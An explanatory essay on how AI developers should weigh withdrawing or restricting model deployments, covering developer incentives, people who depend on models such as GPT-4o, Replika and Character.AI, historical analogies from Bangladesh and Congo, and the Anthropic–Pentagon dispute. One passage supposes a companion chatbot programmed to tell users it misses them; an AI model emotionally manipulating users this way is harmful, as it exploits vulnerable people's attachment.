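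If the model is dangerous because it helps people make biological weapons, the developer can keep the hospital on an allowlist with little added risk while removing the model elsewhere. The triage nurses won't ask for that kind of help, but the developer should still check that nobody can use the hospital's account for other purposes.

### Can a developer judge its own model?

A developer that would lose a lot of money by withdrawing a model has a strong reason to decide that the model is safe enough, and it can do so without lying. Suppose withdrawal would cost the developer $50 million, and the model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $20 billion. The expected harm is $200 million, so withdrawal is worthwhile for society. But if the developer would have to pay at most $2 billion of the damage, its own expected loss is only $20 million, which is less than the cost of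 withdrawal.

The GPT-4o update offers some evidence of this kind of pressure. Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations and user trials looked good, and OpenAI went ahead, a decision it later called wrong. A developer could weigh similar evidence the same way when a model is already earning money.

Some evidence, however, suggests that developers will sometimes accept large losses for safety. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it said came at great cost. But these measures mainly set back OpenAI's own research, and the company was partly responding to pressure from an incident that had already happened. Withdrawing a popular model would also mean breaking promises to customers, some of whom would leave for good.

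The frameworks leave most of the judgement to the companies themselves. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their case depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. The trust can also request an outside review. GovAI found that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

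O'Brien and colleagues suggest several ways to share the decision. Toyota lets any production-line worker halt production, and independent safety boards can pause vaccine trials. AI developers could also pool the cost of withdrawals, as shipowners pool large losses through mutual insurance. In the example above, a fund that covered $40 million of the $50 million cost would make withdrawing the model cheaper for the developer than keeping it. The fund would need strict rules, or developers might release models carelessly because others would pay for the withdrawal.

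Giving outsiders the whole decision is risky because they know less about the model, and a false alarm could needlessly take away the hospital's tool. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. A developer could set both thresholds before release, when it has less revenue to protect. If the model later crosses either threshold, the corresponding restriction should start automatically, and the developer should have to convince someone with no stake in its revenue before lifting it.

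## Who is harmed when a deployment ends, and what are they owed?

Even a well-planned shutdown leaves some people worse off, and many of them have no contract with the developer. A hospital can lose its record summaries because a claims service on the same account broke a new rule, and a teenager can lose a chatbot she talks to every night. The developer usually owes such people time to prepare, a copy of their data and help finding an alternative. It owes more if it encouraged them to depend on the service. Their needs can justify a short delay or continuing a limited service, but companies also use those needs as an excuse to keep a profitable deployment running.

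### Who depends on a model

Dependents differ in what they lose and in whether another product can make up for it.

| Dependent | What the exit takes away | Would a substitute repair the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Business built on the model | Revenue, engineering work, sometimes the whole product | Mostly, if the business survives the move |
| That business's customers | A tool they may not know runs on the model | Yes, but only after their supplier has moved |
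| Public service | The capacity to serve people who can't go elsewhere | Yes, after testing and approval, if staff can cope until then |
| Person attached to a companion or a particular model | A familiar personality, a shared history, comfort | Often only in part |

A business can usually buy another model, so it mainly loses money and time. An interruption in service can still put a small company out of business, and Kim's migration data showed that most affected software changes only after the old model has stopped. The company's customers are in a weaker position because they can't choose the replacement or start the migration themselves. A public hospital has the same problem, and its patients can't easily switch to another hospital.

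The Ethical Trading Initiative advises buyers to map who depends on them from the start of a relationship. A buyer should know what share of a supplier's production it buys, and whether other buyers may leave at the same time. Simultaneous exits matter for AI because so few companies supply the most capable models. Customers can probably switch if one developer bans a use, but they may find no other supplier if four developers adopt the same ban in the same month.

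### Is losing a service a harm?

A developer could object that it isn't harming the hospital. It provided a benefit for a year and then stopped, so the hospital is back where it started, with doctors reading the records themselves.

That would be true if nothing on the wards had changed. But the hospital may have let its records clerks go, and its newer doctors may never have worked without summaries. It would then be worse off than if it had never used the product. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have special responsibilities towards those who are vulnerable to their actions, whether or not they promised anything. On his view, the developer owes the hospital something even without a contract.

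That duty must have a limit, or no company could ever close a popular product. Plausibly, the developer has to manage the transition, and how much it has to do depends on how strongly it encouraged people to depend on the product. A developer that advertised its model to hospitals as a reliable part of daily care encouraged far more dependence than one that labelled its model an experimental preview. By this standard, a company that programs a companion chatbot to tell users it misses them has unusually heavy responsibilities when it withdraws the chatbot.

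### Children dismissed from Bangladesh's garment factories

Ending an arrangement for ethical reasons can hurt the people it is meant to protect, and the best-known evidence comes from Bangladesh. In 1992, US Senator Tom Harkin introduced a bill to ban imports of goods made by children under 15. Congress never passed it, but Bangladeshi garment manufacturers feared losing their American buyers and began dismissing children. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated in *The State of the World's Children 1997* that they dismissed 50,000 children.

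Staff from UNICEF, the International Labour Organization and local charities later visited some of these children and found them crushing stones, hustling on the streets and working in prostitution. UNICEF considered all of these more dangerous and exploitative than sewing clothes. Some mothers had given up their jobs to look after children who were now out of work.

The visits show that some children came to serious harm, but not how many. The total of 50,000 is an estimate. The visitors did not trace a random sample or compare the dismissed children with similar children who had kept their jobs. Retellings that imply most of the 50,000 ended up in prostitution go well beyond this evidence.

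Economists also disagree about what the case implies for bans in general. Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van, in *The Economics of Child Labor* (1998), modelled families that send children to work only when adult wages are too low to live on. In their model, a ban covering the whole labour market can make adult workers scarce enough to raise their wages, so that families no longer need the children's earnings. The Bangladeshi dismissals were limited to a single export industry, and a ban that narrow can't raise wages this way because the children move to other work.

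In July 1995, the manufacturers' association signed an agreement with UNICEF and the International Labour Organization under which factories would stop dismissing children until school places were ready. Children under 14 would then leave for school with a stipend of about $7 a month, and factories would offer their jobs to adult relatives. A survey found roughly 10,000 children still in the factories, so the help came too late for most of those who had already left.

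The pressure came from a proposed law, not a company's own new commitment, so the case is only an analogy for AI developers. It still suggests that a developer can avoid the mistake of 1993 by arranging a substitute before it leaves, such as finding the hospital another supplier before closing its account.

### Congo's mines after the conflict-minerals rule

The evidence from the Democratic Republic of the Congo is statistically stronger. Section 1502 of the 2010 US Dodd-Frank Act requires US-listed companies to investigate and disclose whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products may have financed armed groups in Congo or neighbouring countries. The law did not ban Congolese minerals, but many buyers stopped buying from the region because that was easier than checking each mine.

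*Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea, 2016) uses birth histories from a national household survey to compare infant deaths before and after the policy in villages near the affected mines with deaths in villages elsewhere. It estimates that the policy raised the probability of infant death near the mines by at least 143%, and finds signs that mothers were using less health care for their babies.

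Parker also studied violence, with Bryan Vadheim, in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017). They found that armed groups looted civilians more often and that battles shifted towards gold-mining areas, where the regulation had less effect. They argue that a militia that taxes a tin mine has some reason to protect the miners, but turns to robbery once the mine stops earning. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt repeated the analysis with more precise data over a longer period in *More Legislation, More Violence?* (2018). They estimated that the law increased battles by 44% and looting by 51% in territories with an average number of gold mines.

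Supporters of the law interpret the evidence differently. The Enough Project, which had campaigned for it, reported in 2014 that armed groups and soldiers had left 67% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in one set of surveys. The two accounts could both be true, because fighters who leave a tin mine may go to a gold mine. The law's effects are also hard to separate from those of other events. Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and a new rebellion broke out in 2012. Infant deaths are rare in any small group of villages, so the direction of the infant mortality finding is more certain than the exact percentage. In 2022, the US Government Accountability Office found no empirical evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo.

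An AI developer can produce a similar result with a rule that takes a lot of work to apply case by case. Suppose it forbids customers from issuing medical refusals without review and holds its sales staff responsible for every breach. The staff may then drop all health-care customers, including hospitals that have never issued a refusal.

### When people want one particular model back

In AI, the most visible dependents have been people attached to a single model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored it after users protested. OpenAI later said some paying users had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and preferred the old model's warmth. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, the company gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from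 ChatGPT on 13 February.

OpenAI gave commercial and practical reasons for retiring GPT-4o: it had improved the personality of its newer models, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. It did not retire the model because of a new safety commitment, so the case is only an analogy. The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so most of the users counted could not have chosen it. Also, 0.1% of several hundred million users would still be several hundred thousand people.

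*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined 61,846 public posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to interpret, about 40% gave a reason for keeping the model. Among the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 2% of all the interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them. Wu concludes that, for users, a newer version of a model is not automatically a replacement.

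In 46% of the posts with a specific demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain itself or answer for its decisions. They wanted access to the model in 42%, a fairer transition in about 12%, and compensation or some other redress in just 1%.

These figures describe a campaign, not GPT-4o's users as a whole. The 6,270 accounts averaged nearly ten posts each, so a few very active people could shift the percentages. The data leave out people who switched without complaint or were too upset to post. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sorted the posts into categories. So far, Wu has checked the sorting of reasons on 200 posts, using one human coder and five models, and found reasonable agreement, but has not checked the sorting of demands in the same way. The study also doesn't measure how badly anyone was hurt.

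According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o for seven weeks longer than ordinary subscribers. They had until 3 April, but only inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT they had set up for particular tasks. Everyone's old conversations stayed available, but newer models continued them. The extension makes sense for a company with training materials to rewrite, but the people who described GPT-4o as a relationship were mostly individuals, who had the shorter deadline.

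### Companions: Replika and Character.AI

Replika is an app in which people create an AI friend or partner. In February 2023, its maker, Luka, blocked erotic role-play, which some users had paid for. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told users that the company had added safety measures and filters. Days earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The change resembles a newly adopted commitment, although Luka was under legal pressure.

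Users complained that their companions had turned cold overnight, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied forum posts and surveyed users. They found that people who felt their companion's identity had changed tended to mourn it and to value the new version less. The app still worked, but for these people the change in personality was a loss.

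In late March, Luka let anyone who joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. This exemption is easier to defend than one for the claims service, since the role-play mainly affected adults who wanted it. But if the worry was children, an age check would have fit the reason for the rule better than a joining date. A 15-year-old who signed up in January with a false age would get the feature back, while a 40-year-old who joined in March would not get it.

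Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, is the clearest example of a new commitment ending a service that people depended on. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit. The decision affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

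The company attributed the decision to news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers. It was also facing several lawsuits, including one from a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming obsessed with its chatbots. The new rule was real, but outside pressure was clearly a major reason for it.

Character.AI planned the exit with some care. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes how the company consulted teenagers through a nonprofit, gave them time to download their chats, and arranged support through the mental-health services Koko and ThroughLine. Some were still distressed, including a 13-year-old who said she was losing the memories she had with the bots. Others had used the bots for comfort when they couldn't reach a friend or a therapist. The company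 also offered an interactive story feature as a substitute, which may suit someone who wanted entertainment but not someone who wanted a confidant.

Public services also had to prepare. The California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) directed families to free counselling apps and a crisis line one day before the cut-off. The department acknowledged that experts were still assessing the effects on mental health. A developer that expects its exit to cause distress should contact such agencies when it sets the cut-off date, so they have weeks to prepare.

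Enforcement affects who bears the loss. ParentsTogether, a campaign group, reported that Character.AI did not check the age of people opening adult accounts. Teenagers who had given their real age lost their companions, but those willing to lie could return through adult accounts, which lacked the protections the company had built for minors.

In the claims case, continuing the deployment harms one group of people and ending it harms another. With a companion, both can harm the same teenager, so the developer has to find the least harmful way for that person to stop, rather than decide whose interests count for more. Gradually lowering a daily limit is sensible for most users, although two hours a day is a high starting point. If a conversation turns to suicide, the developer should stop the role-play immediately and connect the teenager with a person.

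### When dependents become an excuse

There is a serious argument for continuing a deployment for the sake of the people who depend on it. They usually did nothing wrong, and their loss is nearly certain and starts on the day of the exit. The benefit of leaving is often speculative because the offending customer may just buy another model. Bangladesh and Congo show that the losses from an exit can include the death or exploitation of children.

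But any company that wants to stay can make the same argument. Many multinationals that stayed in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine pointed to their Russian employees or to ordinary people who needed their products, but B4Ukraine found that most had not done the due diligence to support this. B4Ukraine is a coalition that campaigns for companies to leave Russia, and its finding restates one from its own earlier report, *The Business of Leaving*. The finding should therefore carry less weight than an independent audit would, but some of the individual cases are hard to dismiss.

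Unilever had more than 3,000 employees and four factories in Russia. In March 2022, it stopped its advertising, imports and exports there but kept selling food and hygiene products made in the country, which it called everyday essentials. A year later, it argued that closing would abandon its staff and hand its brands to the state. But it also confirmed that it would comply with Russia's conscription law if the army called up its workers. It sold the business in October 2024. Other employers had protected their staff more directly. Deutsche Bank moved IT staff from Moscow and St Petersburg to Germany, and Goldman Sachs transferred Moscow staff to other countries.

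The Danish insulation maker Rockwool argued that leaving Russia would only give the state a well-functioning business. In January 2026, the state seized its four Russian factories anyway. The Russian subsidiary soon announced a donation of 600 million roubles to support soldiers. B4Ukraine treats this as evidence that delaying an exit does not prevent such outcomes. It is one case seen in hindsight, and a hurried sale in 2022 could also have put the factories in the wrong hands. But Rockwool paid taxes in Russia for nearly four more years and did not avoid the result it had warned about.

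People can suffer when a company leaves, even if the company's evidence of this is poor. Someone who needs a particular medicine has a much stronger claim than someone who prefers a particular soap, but a company that sells both can easily present the two claims as equal. Similarly, an AI developer could cite a hospital to defend keeping an account that mostly serves advertisers.

### How to test the claim

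A developer that says it must continue a deployment for the sake of dependents should be able to show four things:

- who the dependents are, by name or at least by number and type
- what would happen to them if the service stopped, based on asking them or on a trial
- why no substitute would do, including a restricted version of the same service
- what it is doing to end the dependence, and by what date

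Suppose the developer in the claims case wants to keep the software company's account open for the hospital. The developer names the hospital and the 12 wards involved. In a one-day trial without summaries, ward rounds took 40 minutes longer and doctors missed two drug allergies that a pharmacist then caught. The hospital needs 84 days to approve a replacement and has started the process, so the developer sets a closing date 84 days away. This claim is sincere and justifies keeping the summaries running until then, but it doesn't justify the unreviewed refusals, because the wards don't depend on them.

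Unilever could have met the first requirement easily, since it knew who its employees were. Its case on substitutes was much weaker, and B4Ukraine's account of Unilever's 2023 position gives no date for leaving. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, it identified the users who needed more time and explained why, but it also didn't tell them how much time they had. Six months later, it judged that its newer models were good enough and gave those users two weeks' notice.

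The test is hard to meet when a developer has to act within hours, because gathering the evidence takes time. If a claim is plausible, the developer could reasonably continue the service for two weeks while it checks, provided it first restricts the gravest harms. It also can't ask people attached to an AI companion to identify themselves and prove their distress, so it would have to rely on a voluntary survey and usage data without names. If the claim fails, it doesn't justify continuing the deployment, but the developer should still help anyone who turns out to depend on the service.

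### What dependents may be owed

B4Ukraine separates remedy, which repairs a harm the company caused or contributed to, from support, which reduces the foreseeable harm of leaving. Most of those who depend on a deployment are owed support. But a patient whom the claims service wrongly refused may also be owed a remedy, and support for the hospital doesn't meet that obligation.

Letting people export their data is the cheapest form of support, and the developer should offer it to almost everyone. A business needs its instructions to the model, its test cases and any examples it used for fine-tuning. Someone leaving a companion app needs the chat history and the character's description, in a format that another app can read. An export preserves the record of a relationship but not the model. In about 4% of the #keep4o posts that made demands, users asked for long-term preservation or independent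 use, for instance through publication of the model's weights. A developer could consider this for a harmless old model, but releasing the weights of a dangerous one would defeat the purpose of the wind-down, because nobody could restrict the copies.

Migration help can include early access to a replacement, engineering advice and a list of known differences. The Ethical Trading Initiative suggests matching the length of an exit to the supplier's cycle, so that a buyer of fresh produce doesn't leave before the harvest. Similarly, developers could avoid closing a tutoring service just before exams. They need not help a customer rebuild a forbidden use with another company's model.

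A limited continuing service suits dependents who pass the test and can't move in time. It should cover only the use they need, at its current volume, and have a fixed end date. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes such an arrangement, in which organisations can turn on some older models for a limited transition period. Developers tend to offer extensions to their largest customers, who ask for them and have contracts, but need would be a better criterion. A two-person charity that runs a translation line for refugees may need an extra 60 days far more than a bank with its own engineers does.

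People at risk need support from other people. A developer that closes a companion app should arrange this support before the cut-off, tell users about it in the app, and keep it available for some weeks afterwards, when the loss may be hardest. A message with a crisis number is the minimum, but someone who relied on the chatbot because human help was scarce may need an appointment with a person.

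A developer should pay compensation when it could have prevented a loss and did not. Suppose it gives a hospital 30 days' notice, knowing that the hospital needs 84 days to approve a replacement. The hospital hires three temporary clerks for the remaining 54 days at $200 each per day, which costs $32,400. The developer saved itself trouble by leaving early, so it should pay that bill. If it had given 84 days' notice, it would owe the hospital little or nothing.

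The loss of a companion is harder to value in money. The developer should at least refund the unused part of a subscription, and could refund more to people who paid for a feature shortly before it disappeared. Few of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o asked for money, and many more wanted an explanation. OpenAI could have given them a fuller one at almost no cost. Before choosing the retirement date, it could also have asked them what they would lose.

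## When is it better to stay and press the customer to change?

Sometimes a developer can do more good by staying than by leaving, even if it plans the exit well. In the claims case, patients would be better off if the developer could press the software company into adding human review than if the company moved to a less careful supplier. Staying is reasonable when the developer has a fair chance of changing the customer's conduct and sets a date for leaving if the customer doesn't change. But companies easily overestimate their influence, especially when staying also protects their revenue.

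### The UN's decision table

In 2012, the UN human rights office published a table for companies whose business partners are abusing human rights. SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, reproduces it in *Should I stay or should I go?* (2016). The table uses two of the factors from Principle 19: leverage, and how crucial the relationship is to the company.

| | The company has leverage | The company lacks leverage |
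|---|---|---|
| **Crucial relationship** | Try to reduce the risk that the abuse continues | Try to gain leverage and use it. If that fails, consider leaving, or show what the company has done to reduce the abuse and accept the possible consequences of staying |
| **Non-crucial relationship** | Try to reduce the risk. If that fails, take steps to leave | Look for reasonable ways to gain leverage. If none work, consider leaving |

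The table's notes add the other two factors: the harm that leaving would do and, for a crucial relationship, the severity of the abuse.

The table's firmest advice to leave is for companies that have leverage over a partner they don't need. Leverage is a reason to stay, but these companies have already tried to use it without success, and they can leave without losing a crucial partner. If a company's efforts fail with a crucial partner, it probably had less leverage than it thought, and it should follow the advice for companies that lack leverage.

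A company can also reduce its dependence on a partner. SOMO asks whether any business relationship is so crucial that a company couldn't come to rely on it less over time. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue from one customer could look for other customers before it has a reason to confront that one.

### Leverage when the developer is the supplier

A developer's leverage depends on how much the customer needs the model, how easily the customer can switch to another, and how much the developer needs the revenue. The hypothetical figures from earlier sections show how these three factors interact.

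The software company would pay $180,000 to add a review step and $75,000 a month for clinicians, or $1.08 million over the first year. Switching suppliers would require $200,000 for engineering and an extra $30,000 a month in fees, or $560,000 over the same period. Because switching is $520,000 cheaper, a threat to cut the company off would probably lead it to switch rather than add the review step.

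The developer could change this calculation by offering a discount of about $43,000 a month for a year. It could also encourage other developers to adopt the same rule, although competitors need legal advice before agreeing on which customers to refuse. If no other model could read medical claims accurately, the developer would have much more leverage, because the company would have to comply or close its claims service.

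The developer's finances affect whether the customer believes its threat to leave. A customer that pays $100,000 a month to a developer earning $500 million a month knows the developer can easily afford to leave. A customer that provides a fifth of the developer's revenue has good reason to think the developer is bluffing.

### The argument for staying

The argument for staying has four premises:

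1. The developer can change what the customer does.
2. The developer will try to.
3. It would lose that influence by leaving.
4. The customer would replace it with a supplier that allowed at least as much harm.

The developer's ability to change the customer's conduct depends mostly on cost, as in the calculation above. Some changes are also easier to get than others. A company that refuses claims without review to save wages might accept a cheaper form of review, but a company whose whole business is making fake websites has no acceptable version of the service to move to.

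Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the developer will try to change the customer's behavior. Its sales staff want to keep the account, and holding a polite conversation every quarter takes little effort. One of the experts SOMO interviewed warned against using unrealistic or insincere improvement plans to postpone an exit. A developer that claims to be pressing a customer should at least be able to say what it has asked for and what it will do if the customer refuses.

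A developer may still have influence after it leaves. It could offer to return if the customer changes, publish its reasons, or suspend the service while talks continue. Threatening to leave may also be more likely to change the customer's behavior than years of requests. But a developer that has left can no longer see how the customer uses the model, and it may have nothing left that the customer wants.

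If the developer withdraws, the customer might find no replacement, or find one with stricter rules, though people often assume that a replacement would be worse. Suppose the software company's present model wrongly refuses 100 patients a month and a new one would do the same. If switching took two months and clinicians made the decisions in the meantime, withdrawing would prevent 200 wrongful refusals. If the company found no replacement, clinicians would keep making the decisions and the wrongful refusals would stop.

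Suppose also that the developer could stay and press the customer for three months, during which the service would wrongly refuse 300 patients. If the customer changed, wrongful refusals would fall to 10 a month for the rest of the year. If not, the developer would leave. The table gives the expected number of wrongful refusals over 12 months.

| Chance that the customer finds a substitute | Leave now | Stay, with a 50% chance of success | Chance of success needed to justify staying |
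|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 695 | Any |
| 75% | 750 | 608 | 17% |
| 50% | 500 | 520 | 58% |
| 25% | 250 | 433 | None is high enough |

If the customer is certain to find an equally harmful substitute, the developer loses little by pressing for change before it leaves. If the customer probably won't find one, leaving immediately is better even if pressure is sure to work, because staying would allow three months of harm that the developer could have stopped.

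An interim restriction makes the case for staying much stronger. In the earlier example, requiring a clinician to review refusals of urgent treatment cut wrongful refusals from 100 a month to 25. With that restriction in place for the three months, staying would be better in every row as long as pressure had any chance of working. The main risk is that the customer would switch to a rival because of the restriction.

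### Making the threat count

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. SOMO's experts thought the same about business partners. One told SOMO that "you have to be prepared to walk away," and blamed the poor results of social auditing, in which buyers have factories inspected for labour abuses, on buyers who never seriously threatened to leave.

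A developer can make its threat to end the service more believable by writing it into the contract, with a list of prohibited harms and a procedure for termination if they continue. SOMO considers negotiating a new contract or a renewal an especially good time to apply pressure. The customer knows that the developer can decline to sign if it dislikes the customer's conduct. The same threat is weak in the middle of a long contract because the developer would have to pay damages to carry it out.

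But renewal may come too late. The software company's two-year order has 18 months left after April, and by the time it ends the service would have wrongly refused 1,800 patients. The developer should look for earlier opportunities to press for change, such as when the customer asks for a higher usage limit, a discount or a new model.

A partial exit can also add pressure. SOMO lists several steps a buyer could take, including placing no new orders, buying less and ending part of the relationship. An AI developer could freeze the customer's usage, withhold new features, or stop the claims service while continuing the hospital's summaries. SOMO leaves open which of the steps it lists work best in practice.

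Withholding new models may be especially effective because the customer's old model soon falls behind the models its competitors use. But if the newer model makes fewer mistakes, withholding it exposes patients to mistakes that it would have avoided. Gradual pressure also gives the customer time to find another supplier, so a developer with little leverage may do better to use it all at once.

### Does a worse rival excuse the developer?

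Some people think a developer shouldn't supply a harmful use even if a rival would. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and speed up the research. Williams argued that a moral theory that looks only at outcomes misses each person's special responsibility for what he does himself. By that reasoning, the developer is responsible for the refusals its own model makes, and a rival would be responsible for those its model made.

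The UN Guiding Principles partly support this view, because under them having leverage does not justify a company's continuing to contribute to an abuse. A developer that keeps allowing refusals it has condemned in writing is moving towards contributing to one.

The replacement argument also works badly when every developer uses it. If four developers each keep supplying a customer because the other three would step in, the customer has four suppliers, when it might have had none if all four had refused. The result can be worse than any of them wanted, even if each predicted correctly what the others would do.

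Still, leaving doesn't help a patient if a rival's model then denies their cancer drug. Leaving when it could have obtained human review within weeks would put the developer's own innocence ahead of the patient's treatment. This is a good reason to stay and press the customer hard for a few months, but it weakens over time because the developer keeps earning money from conduct it has called unacceptable. A developer that stays only for patients' sake should be willing to give up its profit from processing the claims, for example by spending it on clinicians' reviews.

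### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the best-documented dispute of this kind, the customer ended the relationship. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used special versions for national security work since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

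In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to another military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a term into every contract for AI services. Here the customer adopted a new rule while the developer defended old ones, so the case is only an analogy for a developer that adopts a new commitment.

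Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

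At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

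The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation, told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, and said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Notice & Comment, a Yale law blog, contrasted the Pentagon's approach with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

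The Pentagon then looked for substitutes, and in June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the migration was complete and the rest should be finished by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quoted him praising ChatGPT and Grok as replacements.

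It is less clear when Claude left Maven, the military programme that Google declined to renew in 2018 and that now runs on software from the data company Palantir. Michael told reporters in September that this work had moved "months ago", yet in June Tech Times had described the Pentagon as still testing replacements across its classified systems. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that Claude had already been replaced with no operational impact, but gave no date. Maven could have moved in early summer, before other systems, but both men had reasons to make the change sound quick and easy.

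### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. She also found that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not a supply chain risk under the first law, whose definition covers adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. Her final order still allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

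On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought the broader definition in the second law, passed in 2018, covered Anthropic whatever its motives. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished the company for its views on AI regulation.

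Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges were especially worried about restricted models failing during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that is open about enforcing its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

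The California ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three earlier cases.

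### Dependence, replacement and time

A developer that presses a government to change should expect pressure in return. The Pentagon depended heavily on Claude, and Michael later called it a mistake that the department had relied on a single model. That dependence may have given Anthropic some influence, since on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract wording. But they reached no agreement, and the Pentagon could do far more than stop buying from Anthropic. Anthropic told the California court that the measures against it could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stayed in place.

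Anthropic also had little technical leverage because the Pentagon and its contractors ran their own copies of Claude. The California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after deployment, but the appeals court said that Anthropic shaped each new version through training and that the Pentagon couldn't rely on models "trapped in amber". A developer that hands over a copy of a model therefore has influence mainly when the customer signs a contract or wants an upgrade, while a developer that hosts the model can restrict a use at any time.

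Rivals did step in, as the replacement argument predicts. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to were "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used a replacement for either prohibited purpose, so outsiders cannot tell whether the replacements led to more harm.

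Even if they did, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have been a good way for Anthropic to prevent it. The contractual limits were Anthropic's main means of influencing these uses, and it would have had to give them up to stay. Staying to press for change makes sense only if the developer keeps enough influence to do so.

Exclusion did not end Anthropic's influence either. In April, it briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos around that time. Customers may come back to a developer if they badly want its model.

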